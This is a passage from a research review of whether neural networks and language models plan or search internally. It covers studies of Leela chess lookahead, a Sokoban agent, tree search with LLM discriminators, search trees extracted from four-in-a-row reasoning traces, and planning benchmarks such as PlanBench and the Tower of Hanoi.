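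This is what we would expect if the network compared the lines, but it could also happen if two learned patterns competed without the network evaluating either one. The results for the opponent's moves give another reason to doubt that the network searches. In minimax, a move's value depends on the opponent's best reply, yet patching showed no significant direct role for replies that landed on a different square from the other moves. Probes did detect information about the replies, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be obvious. The evidence for lookahead in this network is therefore stronger than the evidence for search.

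### When the network finds a win and plays something else

Leela's network can also find the winning move in an intermediate layer and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a method called the logit lens to read off the move the network would play if its computation stopped after each layer. Using filters similar to Jenner and colleagues', they found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output was different, and 23,601 that the network solved.

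The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square affected its preference for the correct move, and cutting the same attention connection weakened that preference. But 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour safe positions. When they steered the activations at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made it solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. A learned preference for safety therefore seems to be an important cause of the failures, although steering doesn't show how the network implements that preference.

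Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. A minimax search that had found a forced checkmate would play it, because no other result is worth more. But in Leela's network, lookahead is only one influence on the move, and other learned preferences can outweigh it. So finding lookahead inside a network isn't enough to predict what it will do.

### Planning in a Sokoban agent

The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied comes closer to an internal search. It learned from rewards over 250 million moves, without a planning program or a separate simulator of the game. Its three-layer network is recurrent, meaning it feeds its own state back in as input, and it runs three times before each move.

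The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The predictions usually formed connected routes, including routes from boxes to targets.

To test whether the agent followed these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel to the activations for the start of the long route.

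| Route that the researchers changed | Took the long route after the change | After a similar change using a random probe |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover changes made at each of the three layers. The plans clearly influence what the agent does, but the evidence that it evaluates them is less systematic. That evidence is mainly examples in which the agent drops a blocked route and forms a longer one, or reassigns a box to a different target.

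The agent's plans also became more accurate when the researchers made it stand still for five steps, which let its network run 15 more times. During training, its ability to solve extra levels with this added time developed alongside its plan representations. A recurrent network can therefore plan internally with an adjustable amount of computation.

### What carries over to language models

Neither network is a language model, and Jenner and colleagues say their chess results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models. Leela's network processes the whole board at once, and every square can attend to every other. It was also trained on the results of searches by an earlier network, which may have led it to learn lookahead. The Sokoban agent's activations are laid out like the game's grid, so researchers know where to look for a plan, but they have no similar guide to where a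 language model might represent a plan for an essay or a program.

The experiments show that training can produce lookahead without a built-in planner, and the same kinds of intervention work on language models. Like Leela's network, an ordinary language model has a fixed number of layers for each choice. A looped model can run the same layers repeatedly, as the Sokoban agent does, though it may not use the extra runs to improve a plan.

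### When outside search helps a language model

A chess search program can use accurate evaluators and exact rules. Language models often have to judge partial solutions without either. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) examined how much the quality of these judgements matters in solving mathematics problems and translating questions into database queries. They call the component that judges candidates a discriminator.

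"When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning? It Depends on the Discriminator" compares tree search with re-ranking, a simpler method in which the model writes several complete answers and a discriminator picks one. Tree search needed a discriminator with at least 90% accuracy to do significantly better than re-ranking, and the language models of the time weren't accurate enough. With those models as discriminators, tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods tested and was barely more accurate.

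The discriminator's errors compound over the steps of a search. Suppose a solution has five steps, and at each step the discriminator chooses between a good continuation and a bad one. If it is right 80% of the time and the search never backtracks, the chance that all five choices are correct is 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 90% accuracy the chance is 59%, and at 95% it is 77%. Re-ranking two complete answers takes only one judgement, but it can succeed only if at least one of the answers is correct.

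The study dates from 2024, so its results are now mainly of historical interest as measurements of language models. A stronger model may be a much better discriminator. Tree search still needs accurate judgements, because a larger search gives an inaccurate discriminator more chances to choose a bad path.

Search can also get worse because it allocates its budget badly. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) applied AlphaZero-style search to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. A separate value network estimated whether each partial solution would lead to the right answer. Their modified version, ReSCALE, divides the search budget differently. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on Game24.

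| Budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, AlphaZero-style | Game24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the large AlphaZero-style search generated at least 16,000 tokens per problem and was less accurate than the medium one. The large search did no better than re-ranking 32 complete answers, which scored 53.4% with about 3,500 tokens. The decline of 1.4 percentage points on Game24 is less certain, because the scores varied by about one point between settings.

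The researchers examined the search trees for wrong answers and found that the program kept returning to a few steps it had favoured early. A larger search budget made this worse, because the program chose the step it had visited most and neglected alternatives that might have been better.

ReSCALE's main remedy is Sequential Halving. With eight candidate steps and a budget of 24 simulations, it first gives each candidate one simulation and drops the worst four. It then gives the remaining four two simulations each and drops two, and finally gives the last two four simulations each and picks the better one. ReSCALE also uses a different kind of random noise to vary the initial candidates. In a separate test on GSM8K, the complete method scored 60.1%. Removing Sequential Halving lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

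The improvement required no change to the language model or its training. This supports the view that the capabilities are separate, since a search can fail because of how it allocates its budget, even with the same candidates and evaluator. So a larger budget doesn't guarantee a better decision.

### Whether the difference is only one of budget

Training can turn the results of a search into a policy. Leela's policy network learns to predict how often a search will visit each move, so a later version may immediately choose a move that an earlier version needed hundreds of simulations to find. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer learned from Stockfish in a similar way. If a network reaches the same decision in one pass, it may seem arbitrary to say that only the slower system can search.

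A small search can also fit inside a forward pass. A network could work through the first section's four-ending tree in a few layers, and Cruz's results suggest that Leela's network handles more than one line at once. An outside program that always stops after 100 simulations also has a fixed limit on its computation. On this view, explicit search and learned lookahead do the same kind of work and differ only in implementation and in how much they can do.

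The objection is convincing for small searches but less so when the tree is too large for the network to cover, because training has then largely determined which parts the network leaves out. An external search can find during a game that its top-ranked line fails and use its remaining computation on other lines. A recurrent network might do this internally, so the important difference is whether the system can redirect and extend its computation, rather than whether people can see it.

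So far, networks have also not fully compressed search into a policy. The 412-point gap in Ruoss and colleagues' results is one example, and Leela's policy is also weaker than the searches it learned to imitate. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, and it visited the correct move most often in 99.4% of them. They had chosen puzzles that the policy failed, so this figure exaggerates the average gap, but it shows that the training method would have rewarded the correct move. These positions probably never came up in training, and the policy applied a preference that usually works. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger networks would close the gap to Stockfish.

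### Tests that could tell them apart

The simplest test for search is to keep the weights fixed and increase the compute budget. A system that searches should often do better, especially on problems where the decisive consequence comes later. But improvement doesn't prove that a system is searching. GPT-6 Astra did better on competition mathematics with filler tokens, which may only have given it more room for parallel computation. A lack of improvement doesn't rule out search either, as the AlphaZero-style results on GSM8K show.

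Researchers could also test a system by changing a rule. If knights could no longer capture, a programmer could update the simulator used by an external search, and the search would immediately stop considering those captures. A policy network that had learned the old rules might keep making plans that depend on those captures. The test works only if the system can update how it predicts the results of moves. Schultz and colleagues' model has the rules of chess in its weights, so it might fail even though it searches. With a general language model, researchers could state the new rule in the prompt and check whether the model's first move takes account of effects several moves later.

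The most direct test for hidden search is to change the predicted consequence of one option and nothing else. Cruz's experiment comes close, but it disrupted the squares involved in a sequence of moves, so it may have removed the sequence itself and not just lowered its value. To run this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet, with "rabbit" and "habit" as the options, researchers would have to find where the model represents how good a line each word would produce, if it represents this at all, and lower the estimate for "rabbit" without suppressing the word. If the model then switched to "habit", that would be evidence that it had compared the two.

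## What models do with the search they write out

When a model writes out its search, researchers can read which moves it considered, then delete parts of the text to see whether its decision changes. This is much harder when the search happens in a network's activations. But the written search may have little effect on the decision, because the model can choose a move in some other way.

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with a board game. They conclude that language models write out sequences of future moves but choose as if they had looked only one move ahead. (This is a different team from the Chen, White and colleagues of the previous section.)

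### Search trees from four-in-a-row

In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns. The first to get four pieces in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go in any empty square. The researchers chose this game because psychologists had already modelled how people play it and it probably appears less often in training data than chess.

The researchers ran a tournament with 27 entrants, counting some models twice at different reasoning settings, and every pair played four games. For 13 entrants, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the developers release only summaries of the reasoning. The researchers therefore analysed the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete chains of thought.

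GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree. For example, if a model considers one move and two possible replies to it, then a second move without any reply, the tree has a breadth of 2 because the model considered two moves of its own. Its depth is 2 plies, where a ply is one move by one player.

To check the trees GPT-5 extracted, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5 found the same maximum depth in 98.6% of them and exactly the same tree in 75%. Most of the other trees differed only slightly, and GPT-5 didn't systematically miss deeper moves, so extraction errors are unlikely to explain the main results.

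The average maximum depth was 1.78 plies, ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 across models. Models that wrote larger trees won more games. When the researchers used breadth and depth together to predict win rates, breadth was a significant predictor (p = 0.0025) and depth wasn't (p = 0.82).

This is weak evidence that depth makes no difference. The comparison has only 14 entrants, and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so the two effects are hard to separate. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, won more games at its high reasoning setting than at medium, with the same weights. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that more search improves play. But the higher setting may also make the model read the board more carefully, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a larger search tree.

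### Three models of how a move is chosen

The researchers next asked which rule best predicts a language model's move from its written tree. All the rules score a board with the same formula. It adds points for pieces near the centre and for unblocked lines of two, three or four, and subtracts points for the opponent's lines. The researchers fitted the formula's weights separately for each language model.

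The one-move rule, which they call myopic, scores the board immediately after each candidate move and ignores the rest of the tree. The full-tree rule scores the last board on each line and passes the values back by minimax. The discounted rule mixes the two. When the opponent is about to move, it values a board s as

V(s) = (1 − γ) × score(s) + γ × (lowest value after any reply in the tree)

On the model's own turn, the rule uses the highest value instead of the lowest. The rule ignores deeper moves when γ is 0 and uses the full tree when γ is 1. All three rules convert the values into probabilities, so higher-valued moves are more likely.

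The example tree from the first section shows how the rules differ. Move A looked worth 5 before the opponent's reply but was worth 1 or 4 after it, while move B looked worth 3 before the reply and was worth 2 or 6 after it.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Predicted chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-move (γ = 0) | 5 | 3 | 88% |
| Discounted (γ = 0.5) | 3 | 2.5 | 62% |
| Full-tree (γ = 1) | 1 | 2 | 27% |

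A language model that wrote out this tree and then played A would count as evidence for the one-move rule.

The one-move rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 entrants with enough data. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the move correctly, the one-move rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. When the researchers fitted γ to the data, it was near zero for every model. They infer that the models don't pass information from deeper moves back to their first move.

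The result partly depends on the scoring formula. With a more general formula, γ was still zero for ten entrants, but it was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at its high setting, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium. The one-move rule still fitted every entrant better than the full-tree rule, but these three may have made some use of deeper moves.

The one-move rule also includes some foresight, because a move that fails to block an opponent's three in a row with an open end leaves a board with a low score. If a language model writes "if I don't block, they win" and blocks for that reason, the rule would predict the same move without considering the opponent's reply. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games, so this kind of foresight seems to matter.

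Incomplete trees could put the full-tree rule at a further disadvantage. If a model writes out a dangerous reply to its favourite move but no replies to the alternatives, the rule scores the favourite after the opponent has improved their position and the alternatives before the opponent has moved. The favourite then looks worse simply because the model analysed it more thoroughly. The discounted rule has the same problem, which could push the fitted γ towards zero.

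To check that their method could tell the rules apart, the researchers generated artificial choices from each rule using the real trees. The fit identified the correct rule for 12 of the 13 entrants. This makes a fitting error unlikely, but a language model might use its tree in a way that none of the rules describes.

### Deleting parts of the written search

Chen and colleagues tested whether the written search affects the decision by deleting parts of three models' traces. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with the candidate move it covered and its search depth in plies. The researchers removed some paragraphs, gave each model the edited trace as its own reasoning, and made it choose a move almost immediately. They always removed the paragraphs that stated the final decision, so the model couldn't copy it.

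The table shows how often the move changed. Each range covers the three models. A branch is all the analysis of one candidate move.

| Text removed | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole branch | 32.0–60.2% | 0.0–1.2% |
| Same, but with first-move paragraphs restored | 2.5–4.5% | 0.0–2.1% |
| Same, but with opponent-reply paragraphs also restored | 2.1–3.7% | 0.0–1.7% |

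Removing only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves, so the written analysis of the chosen move matters. Nearly all of its effect comes from the paragraphs that mention only the first move. Restoring paragraphs about the opponent's replies made almost no further difference.

The deletion test could miss an effect of the deeper analysis. A model may work through several replies and then write "so this move looks strong". That sentence mentions only the first move, so the researchers would probably have restored it with the shallow paragraphs. If the deeper analysis led to that verdict, deleting only the analysis would leave the decision unchanged. A fairer test would delete the deeper analysis as soon as the model had written it, then let the model write a verdict without it.

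Redundancy is another reason for caution, as it was in the rhyme experiments. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting a single step from a reasoning trace, even an important one, rarely makes a meaningful difference, and suggests that the model recovers the answer from other steps.

Even with all the written analysis of its chosen move removed, each model still chose the same move in 40% to 68% of cases, so those decisions didn't depend on that analysis. The model may have relied on its opening description of the board and its threats, or worked out the move in its hidden activations.

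### Comparing the models with people

Chen and colleagues contrast the models' average depth of 1.78 plies with the 4 to 6 moves estimated for people playing the same game. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the human estimate. The researchers couldn't observe people's planning directly, so they fitted a search program to each player's moves and measured the length of the best line in the program's tree. The program correctly predicted 40.8% of moves in games between people, and its searches partly matched players' eye movements and response times.

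These depths aren't directly comparable, because one counts moves written in a trace and the other comes from a fitted program. People report looking fewer moves ahead than the program's estimate. Van Opheusden and colleagues also explain that their program plans later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after its choice is settled. When they made it stop earlier, the estimated depth fell.

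Deeper search seems to account for only part of human expertise, although Chen and colleagues describe it as the main source. Over five sessions, 30 players gained about 90 Elo points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute about 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features of the board. In another experiment, players with more time per move planned more deeply but didn't play any better.

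Beginners at a game also seem to look only a short way ahead. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied more than 1,000 people and 121 games, nearly all of them new to the participants. A program that looks one move ahead generally captured how beginners chose moves. It also came closer to people's predictions of who would win than a program that looks about five moves ahead. The language models' choices may therefore resemble those of human beginners, even though the models' traces look more like expert analysis.

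Looking only a short way ahead can also be sensible. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* found that people's initial plans were best explained by the smallest planning depth each problem required. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models may ignore deep predictions because those predictions are unreliable. Errors compound with each predicted move, so a decision based on a long line of predicted moves could be worse than one based on the board after the first move.

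They also suggest that transformers may be poor at passing values back through a tree spread over a long text, or that models may learn to respond to obvious threats instead of using minimax. Researchers could separate unreliability from these explanations by inserting correct deep analysis into the traces, in positions where it recommends a different move. A model that ignores its own predictions only because they are unreliable should use correct ones more, if it can recognise that they are better.

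The results come from one game, four-in-a-row. Of the 14 entrants, 13 are open models, and none belongs to the generation of GPT-6 Astra. The results are good evidence that these models often don't need their written lookahead to choose a move in this game, but a task that can't be solved from the current position alone might give a different result.

### When written backtracking helps

In four-in-a-row, nobody knows what search procedure a model learned. Training small models on searches written by a program lets researchers compare each model with the procedure it was taught.

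*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) did this with CountDown, a game in which a player combines four numbers to reach a target. In one example, the numbers are 96, 11, 78 and 22, and the target is 16. The program first tries 96 − 78 = 18 and 22 − 11 = 11, but 18 and 11 can't make 16, so it goes back. A solution is 96 − 78 = 18, 22 ÷ 11 = 2, and 18 − 2 = 16.

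The researchers trained one 17-million-parameter model on complete searches, including the dead ends, and another on only the correct solutions. The first model searches within a single long answer, while the second writes several separate answers and gets credit if any of them is correct. This scoring is reasonable here because a program can easily check the answers.

With the same amount of computation, the model trained only on solutions did better on CountDown, while the model that backtracked did better on hard Sudoku puzzles. One reason seems to be the depth of the search tree, since a CountDown solution takes three operations and the Sudoku puzzles had 50 to 60 empty squares. Joining two CountDown problems into a deeper one narrowed the gap and in some cases reversed it.

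Backtracking hurt performance on CountDown partly because the model copied an inefficient search. The program that produced the training examples solved only 57% of the problems, and the model made mistakes on many of the same ones. Larger models did better when trained only on solutions, but not when trained on these examples.

Writing every step also seems to have made the model less likely to do any of the search internally. Qin and colleagues trained another version on the same searches with one intermediate step left out, so the model had to work out that step without writing it. This version solved 124 of 200 test problems, compared with 102 for the original. It failed on 19 problems that the original had solved but solved 41 that the original had not. A written search can therefore work better when the model does a little lookahead in its hidden activations.

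The researchers further trained the backtracking model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers on problems it had already trained on. It then solved nearly 70% of the test problems, more than the program it had learned from, and its pattern of mistakes became less like the program's. This is evidence that rewards can improve a written search, but it doesn't show how much each written step contributes to the answer.

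### Finding a plan and failing to use it

A written search is useful only if the model can determine how its steps connect. Suppose a model navigating a grid moves up twice, hits a wall, and then writes that moving left leads to a new square. If the model doesn't record whether it moved left from its latest position or an earlier one, it has to infer this when it later assembles its route.

In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) tested a simple remedy called a parent pointer. They numbered every position in the search and required each new step to include the number of the position it started from. They trained two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on the same searches, one with these numbers and one without, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct and short searches.

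| Task | Solved without pointers | Solved with pointers | Search steps without | Search steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging stacks of blocks | 97.3% | 100% | 8.25 | 7.31 |
| Navigating a grid | 94.9% | 100% | 14.80 | 14.28 |
| Sokoban with two boxes | 85.9% | 89.6% | 63.54 | 52.82 |

Without pointers, the model solved fewer problems on all three tasks than an outside search program guided by the same language model, even though the program showed the model only one position at a time. With pointers, it matched or slightly beat the program on two of the tasks. On the third, Sokoban, the program still solved more puzzles (99.1%), but it had the advantage of always calculating the next position correctly. When Kang and colleagues prevented the model with pointers from writing illegal moves, it solved 98.9% and needed fewer search steps than the program.

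Many of the remaining failures occurred after the search had succeeded. Without pointers, in 71% of failed Sokoban attempts, or about 10% of all puzzles, the model visited every position needed for a solution but then wrote an incorrect plan. With pointers, this happened in 45% of failures, or about 5% of all puzzles.

Kang and colleagues tested only one small model on three tasks, so larger models may keep track of a search without pointers. Pointers also make a search easier for people to follow, but they don't guarantee that the final answer comes from that search.

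### Evidence that a decision used a search

Researchers can test for patterns that deciding by search should produce. If a tic-tac-toe board is rotated, the consequences of each move rotate with it, so a player who relies on search should usually choose the corresponding move. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to reason in writing before choosing a move. Reinforcement learning raised the models' accuracy to between 27% and 76%, depending on the model and training. But when the researchers rotated or reflected boards, the models chose corresponding moves only about 57% of the time.

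The 57% figure is low enough to suggest that the models often relied on how the prompt presented the board, although even a searcher could fall short of 100% by choosing differently among equally good moves. The models' internal features mostly tracked whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. There were only weak signs of strategic concepts such as a double threat.

The previous section proposed testing for hidden search by changing the predicted consequence of one option. This is easier when the search is written out. If a model rejects a move in its trace because the opponent could win afterwards, researchers could replace that prediction with a claim that the opponent has no winning reply, and edit any sentences that repeat the original prediction. If the model's choice doesn't change, the choice may not depend on the written search, or the model may have checked the new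 claim against the board and detected that it is false.

Models can also revise an answer without writing down the alternatives. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model that reasons in hidden activations over several steps. In 32% of cases, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another for at least three. The answer it abandoned was usually the wrong option that most resembled the question, and accuracy was higher when it switched. This looks like error correction, although switching doesn't prove that the model compared the answers' consequences.

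## What planning benchmarks can and cannot show

A planning benchmark gives a model a starting situation, a set of allowed actions and a goal, then checks whether the model's answer reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, the most common test, a hand moves blocks one at a time between stacks and a table. In an example from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a yellow block sits on an orange one, a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one.

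GPT-4 took the yellow block off and put it on the table, did the same with the red block, then picked up the orange block and stacked it on the red one. This took six actions, but four would have been enough, because nothing was on the red block and it could have stayed where it was. A checking program runs a plan step by step to test whether every action is legal and the final arrangement is correct, so the six-action and four-action plans both pass.

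GPT-4 could have produced its plan by following a simple rule, which is to put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up. The rule always works in Blocksworld, and a model that follows it never has to compare two possible moves. The checking program's result doesn't show whether GPT-4 used this rule, remembered a similar problem or looked ahead.

### Five routes to a correct plan

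| Route | What the model does | Control that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Repeats a solution it saw in training | New problems with unfamiliar names |
| Rule of thumb | Follows a rule that works without lookahead | Problems on which simple rules fail |
| Implicit planning | Works out later steps in its hidden activations | More dependent steps than the model can manage without writing |
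| Written search | Tries out sequences in its chain of thought | An immediate answer, with reasoning switched off |
| Tool | Gives the problem to a search program | No code or outside software |

Implicit planning is the hardest explanation to rule out when a model solves a problem, because nobody can switch off the model's hidden activations. Researchers can first find the depth at which the model's answers without written reasoning are no better than guesses, then test it on deeper problems. If the model solves these only with written reasoning, its hidden activations were probably not enough on their own, though they may still have helped with each written step.

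Most benchmarks apply only one or two of these controls. Chen and colleagues point out in their study of four-in-a-row that both sides of the debate about whether language models can plan have relied mainly on results, without examining the reasoning that produced them.

### The claim that language models can't plan

PlanBench contains about 26,250 prompts covering eight kinds of task, such as writing a plan, checking one and replanning after an unexpected change. It also includes disguised problems to test whether models rely on familiar wording. These replace the names of actions and objects with misleading words, in a version called Mystery Blocksworld, or with random strings, but the underlying problem stays the same. A classical planner, a program that searches a formal description of the problem, does equally well on the original and disguised versions because it doesn't use the meanings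 of the names.

Early language models did far worse on the disguised problems. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), Llama 3.1 405B had the best score on ordinary Blocksworld among the models compared. It solved 62.6% of 600 problems without a worked example, but only 0.8% of the disguised ones. Telling GPT-4 how to translate the disguised words back raised its score only to 10%.

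In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) conclude that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves, and argue that they retrieve approximate matches from their training data. They distinguish knowing about plans from assembling one that works. A model can list the usual parts of a wedding plan, but an executable plan has to handle actions that interfere with each other. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal.

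Asking GPT-4 to check its own solutions to a graph-colouring problem didn't help either. Its results got worse, because it rejected correct answers and moved on to wrong ones. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed having a language model suggest plans and reliable outside programs check them.

They also argued that a system can't be doing principled reasoning if it takes the same time to produce each token no matter how hard the question is. This is reasonable for a single forward pass, which has a fixed depth, but it applies much less to a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers. OpenAI released such a model later that year.

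### Results since 2024

In Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati's tests, the model o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of Mystery Blocksworld problems and 37.3% of a new set disguised with random strings. It solved only 23.6% of 110 longer problems that needed at least 20 actions.

The researchers also changed 100 problems so that no plan could succeed. o1-preview identified 27 of them as unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54. A complete search would have found no solution, so these answers suggest that o1-preview often wrote a plausible plan without searching thoroughly. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 standard problems in about a quarter of a second each. In a follow-up paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) combined o1 with external programs that checked its plans. This improved its results and ensured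 that the combined system gave only correct plans.

PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compare language models with leading classical planners on harder problems. They generated 360 problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They turned off the language models' tools and checked every plan with a validation program. The best of the classical planners, Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes per problem. The paper has since been updated with a Google model from 2026.

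| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

If planning means producing a valid plan without outside software, these results contradict the claim that language models can't plan. Gemini's lead over the classical planner Scorpion Maidu, however, depends on the choice of domains. Leaving out either Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) or Spanner would put Scorpion Maidu ahead. Gemini did best on these two domains, which both involve repetitive patterns of actions.

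The random names also didn't fully rule out recall. In its written reasoning, Gemini repeatedly recognised four of the domains, including Sokoban, from their structure, but it never recognised the other four. Disguising the names reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group, so recognising a domain didn't noticeably help it cope with the disguise. It still solved 134 problems in the unrecognised group, which is good evidence that it didn't depend on identifying a familiar puzzle.

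Rules of thumb may still explain part of Gemini's success. In Blocksworld, it often moved every block to the table and then built the goal arrangement, as GPT-4 had done. A long plan is also weak evidence that a model looked far ahead. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan in Miconic, a domain about lifts, but a model can solve Miconic problems by collecting passengers one at a time and taking each to the right floor.

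The results provide little evidence about implicit planning, because the models could write out their reasoning. Gemini generally wrote more on the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

### What a score can hide

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 33% of Mystery Blocksworld problems by itself, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 97%. When GPT-5.4 translated each problem into a formal description and passed it to a classical planner, the success rate rose to 100%. The planner did the search, so the improvement shows only that GPT-5.4 could describe the problems correctly.

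The gap between the two models may reflect how much each reasoned before answering as well as how well it can plan. The grading is also uncertain. GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer matched a reference answer, and its scores differed by up to 12 percentage points when it graded the same answers three times. A judge that relies too heavily on the reference may also reject a valid alternative, such as GPT-4's six-action plan.

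Reference answers can be misleading too. In a trip-planning test, La Malfa and colleagues found that the reference answers counted a travel day toward the stay in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only toward the city of departure, so they lost marks for a reasonable interpretation.

A single score can also combine abilities that improve at different rates. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems. A statistical model with two abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers better than a model with one. The researchers interpret one ability as judging which actions are possible now and what they would change, and the other as working out what can be reached at all and which conditions every successful plan must meet at some point.

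In the best-fitting model, the chance of a correct answer is the product of a chance for each ability:

P(correct) = P(local steps) × P(reachability)

If a model needs to both judge local steps and handle reachability correctly, and its chances of doing so are 0.9 and 0.3, it succeeds 27% of the time. Raising the first chance to 0.99 increases the success rate only to about 30%. Larger models and written reasoning improved the ability to judge local steps but did little for reachability, so an overall score could rise while the weakness in reachability remained.

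The answer format also made a large difference. With written reasoning, the models were right 63% of the time on yes-or-no questions about which actions could ever become possible, but only 2.8% of the time when they had to produce the answer themselves. Guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no question, so 63% is a skill of only 0.26 on the scale Xu and colleagues used for star graphs.

Huang and colleagues then gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a complete list of what could be reached. Its accuracy on one of these tasks rose from 57% to 70%, and a false list lowered it sharply. So the model could use the results of a search that it had trouble doing itself.

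### Long answers and accumulated errors

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves. The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

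On small puzzles, models without long written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and neither kind solved any of the large ones. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a correct method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

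A long answer can fail without any planning limit, because a single wrong move spoils it. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, the probability of m correct moves is p^m. Ten discs need 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 moves. A model that is right 99.9% of the time per move therefore finishes without error with a probability of

0.999^1023 ≈ 0.36

The table gives the same calculation for other sizes and accuracies.

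| Discs | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the success rate. A rate of 90% falls to about 81% with one more disc, then to 66%, 43% and 19% with the next three. Small errors can therefore cause what looks like a collapse, although they don't explain why the models wrote less reasoning.

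The puzzle also requires very little lookahead. A player can solve it by moving the smallest disc one peg along in a fixed direction on every other turn, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc on the turns in between. A model may succeed just by following this rule, or fail after hundreds of moves because it lost track of the discs. To test for accumulated errors, researchers could record where the first wrong move occurs. If the error rate is constant, a model that has made no mistakes so far should be about as likely to get its next move wrong early in the answer as late.

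*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, found a clear mistake in another of the puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the original study still counted models as wrong for not solving it.

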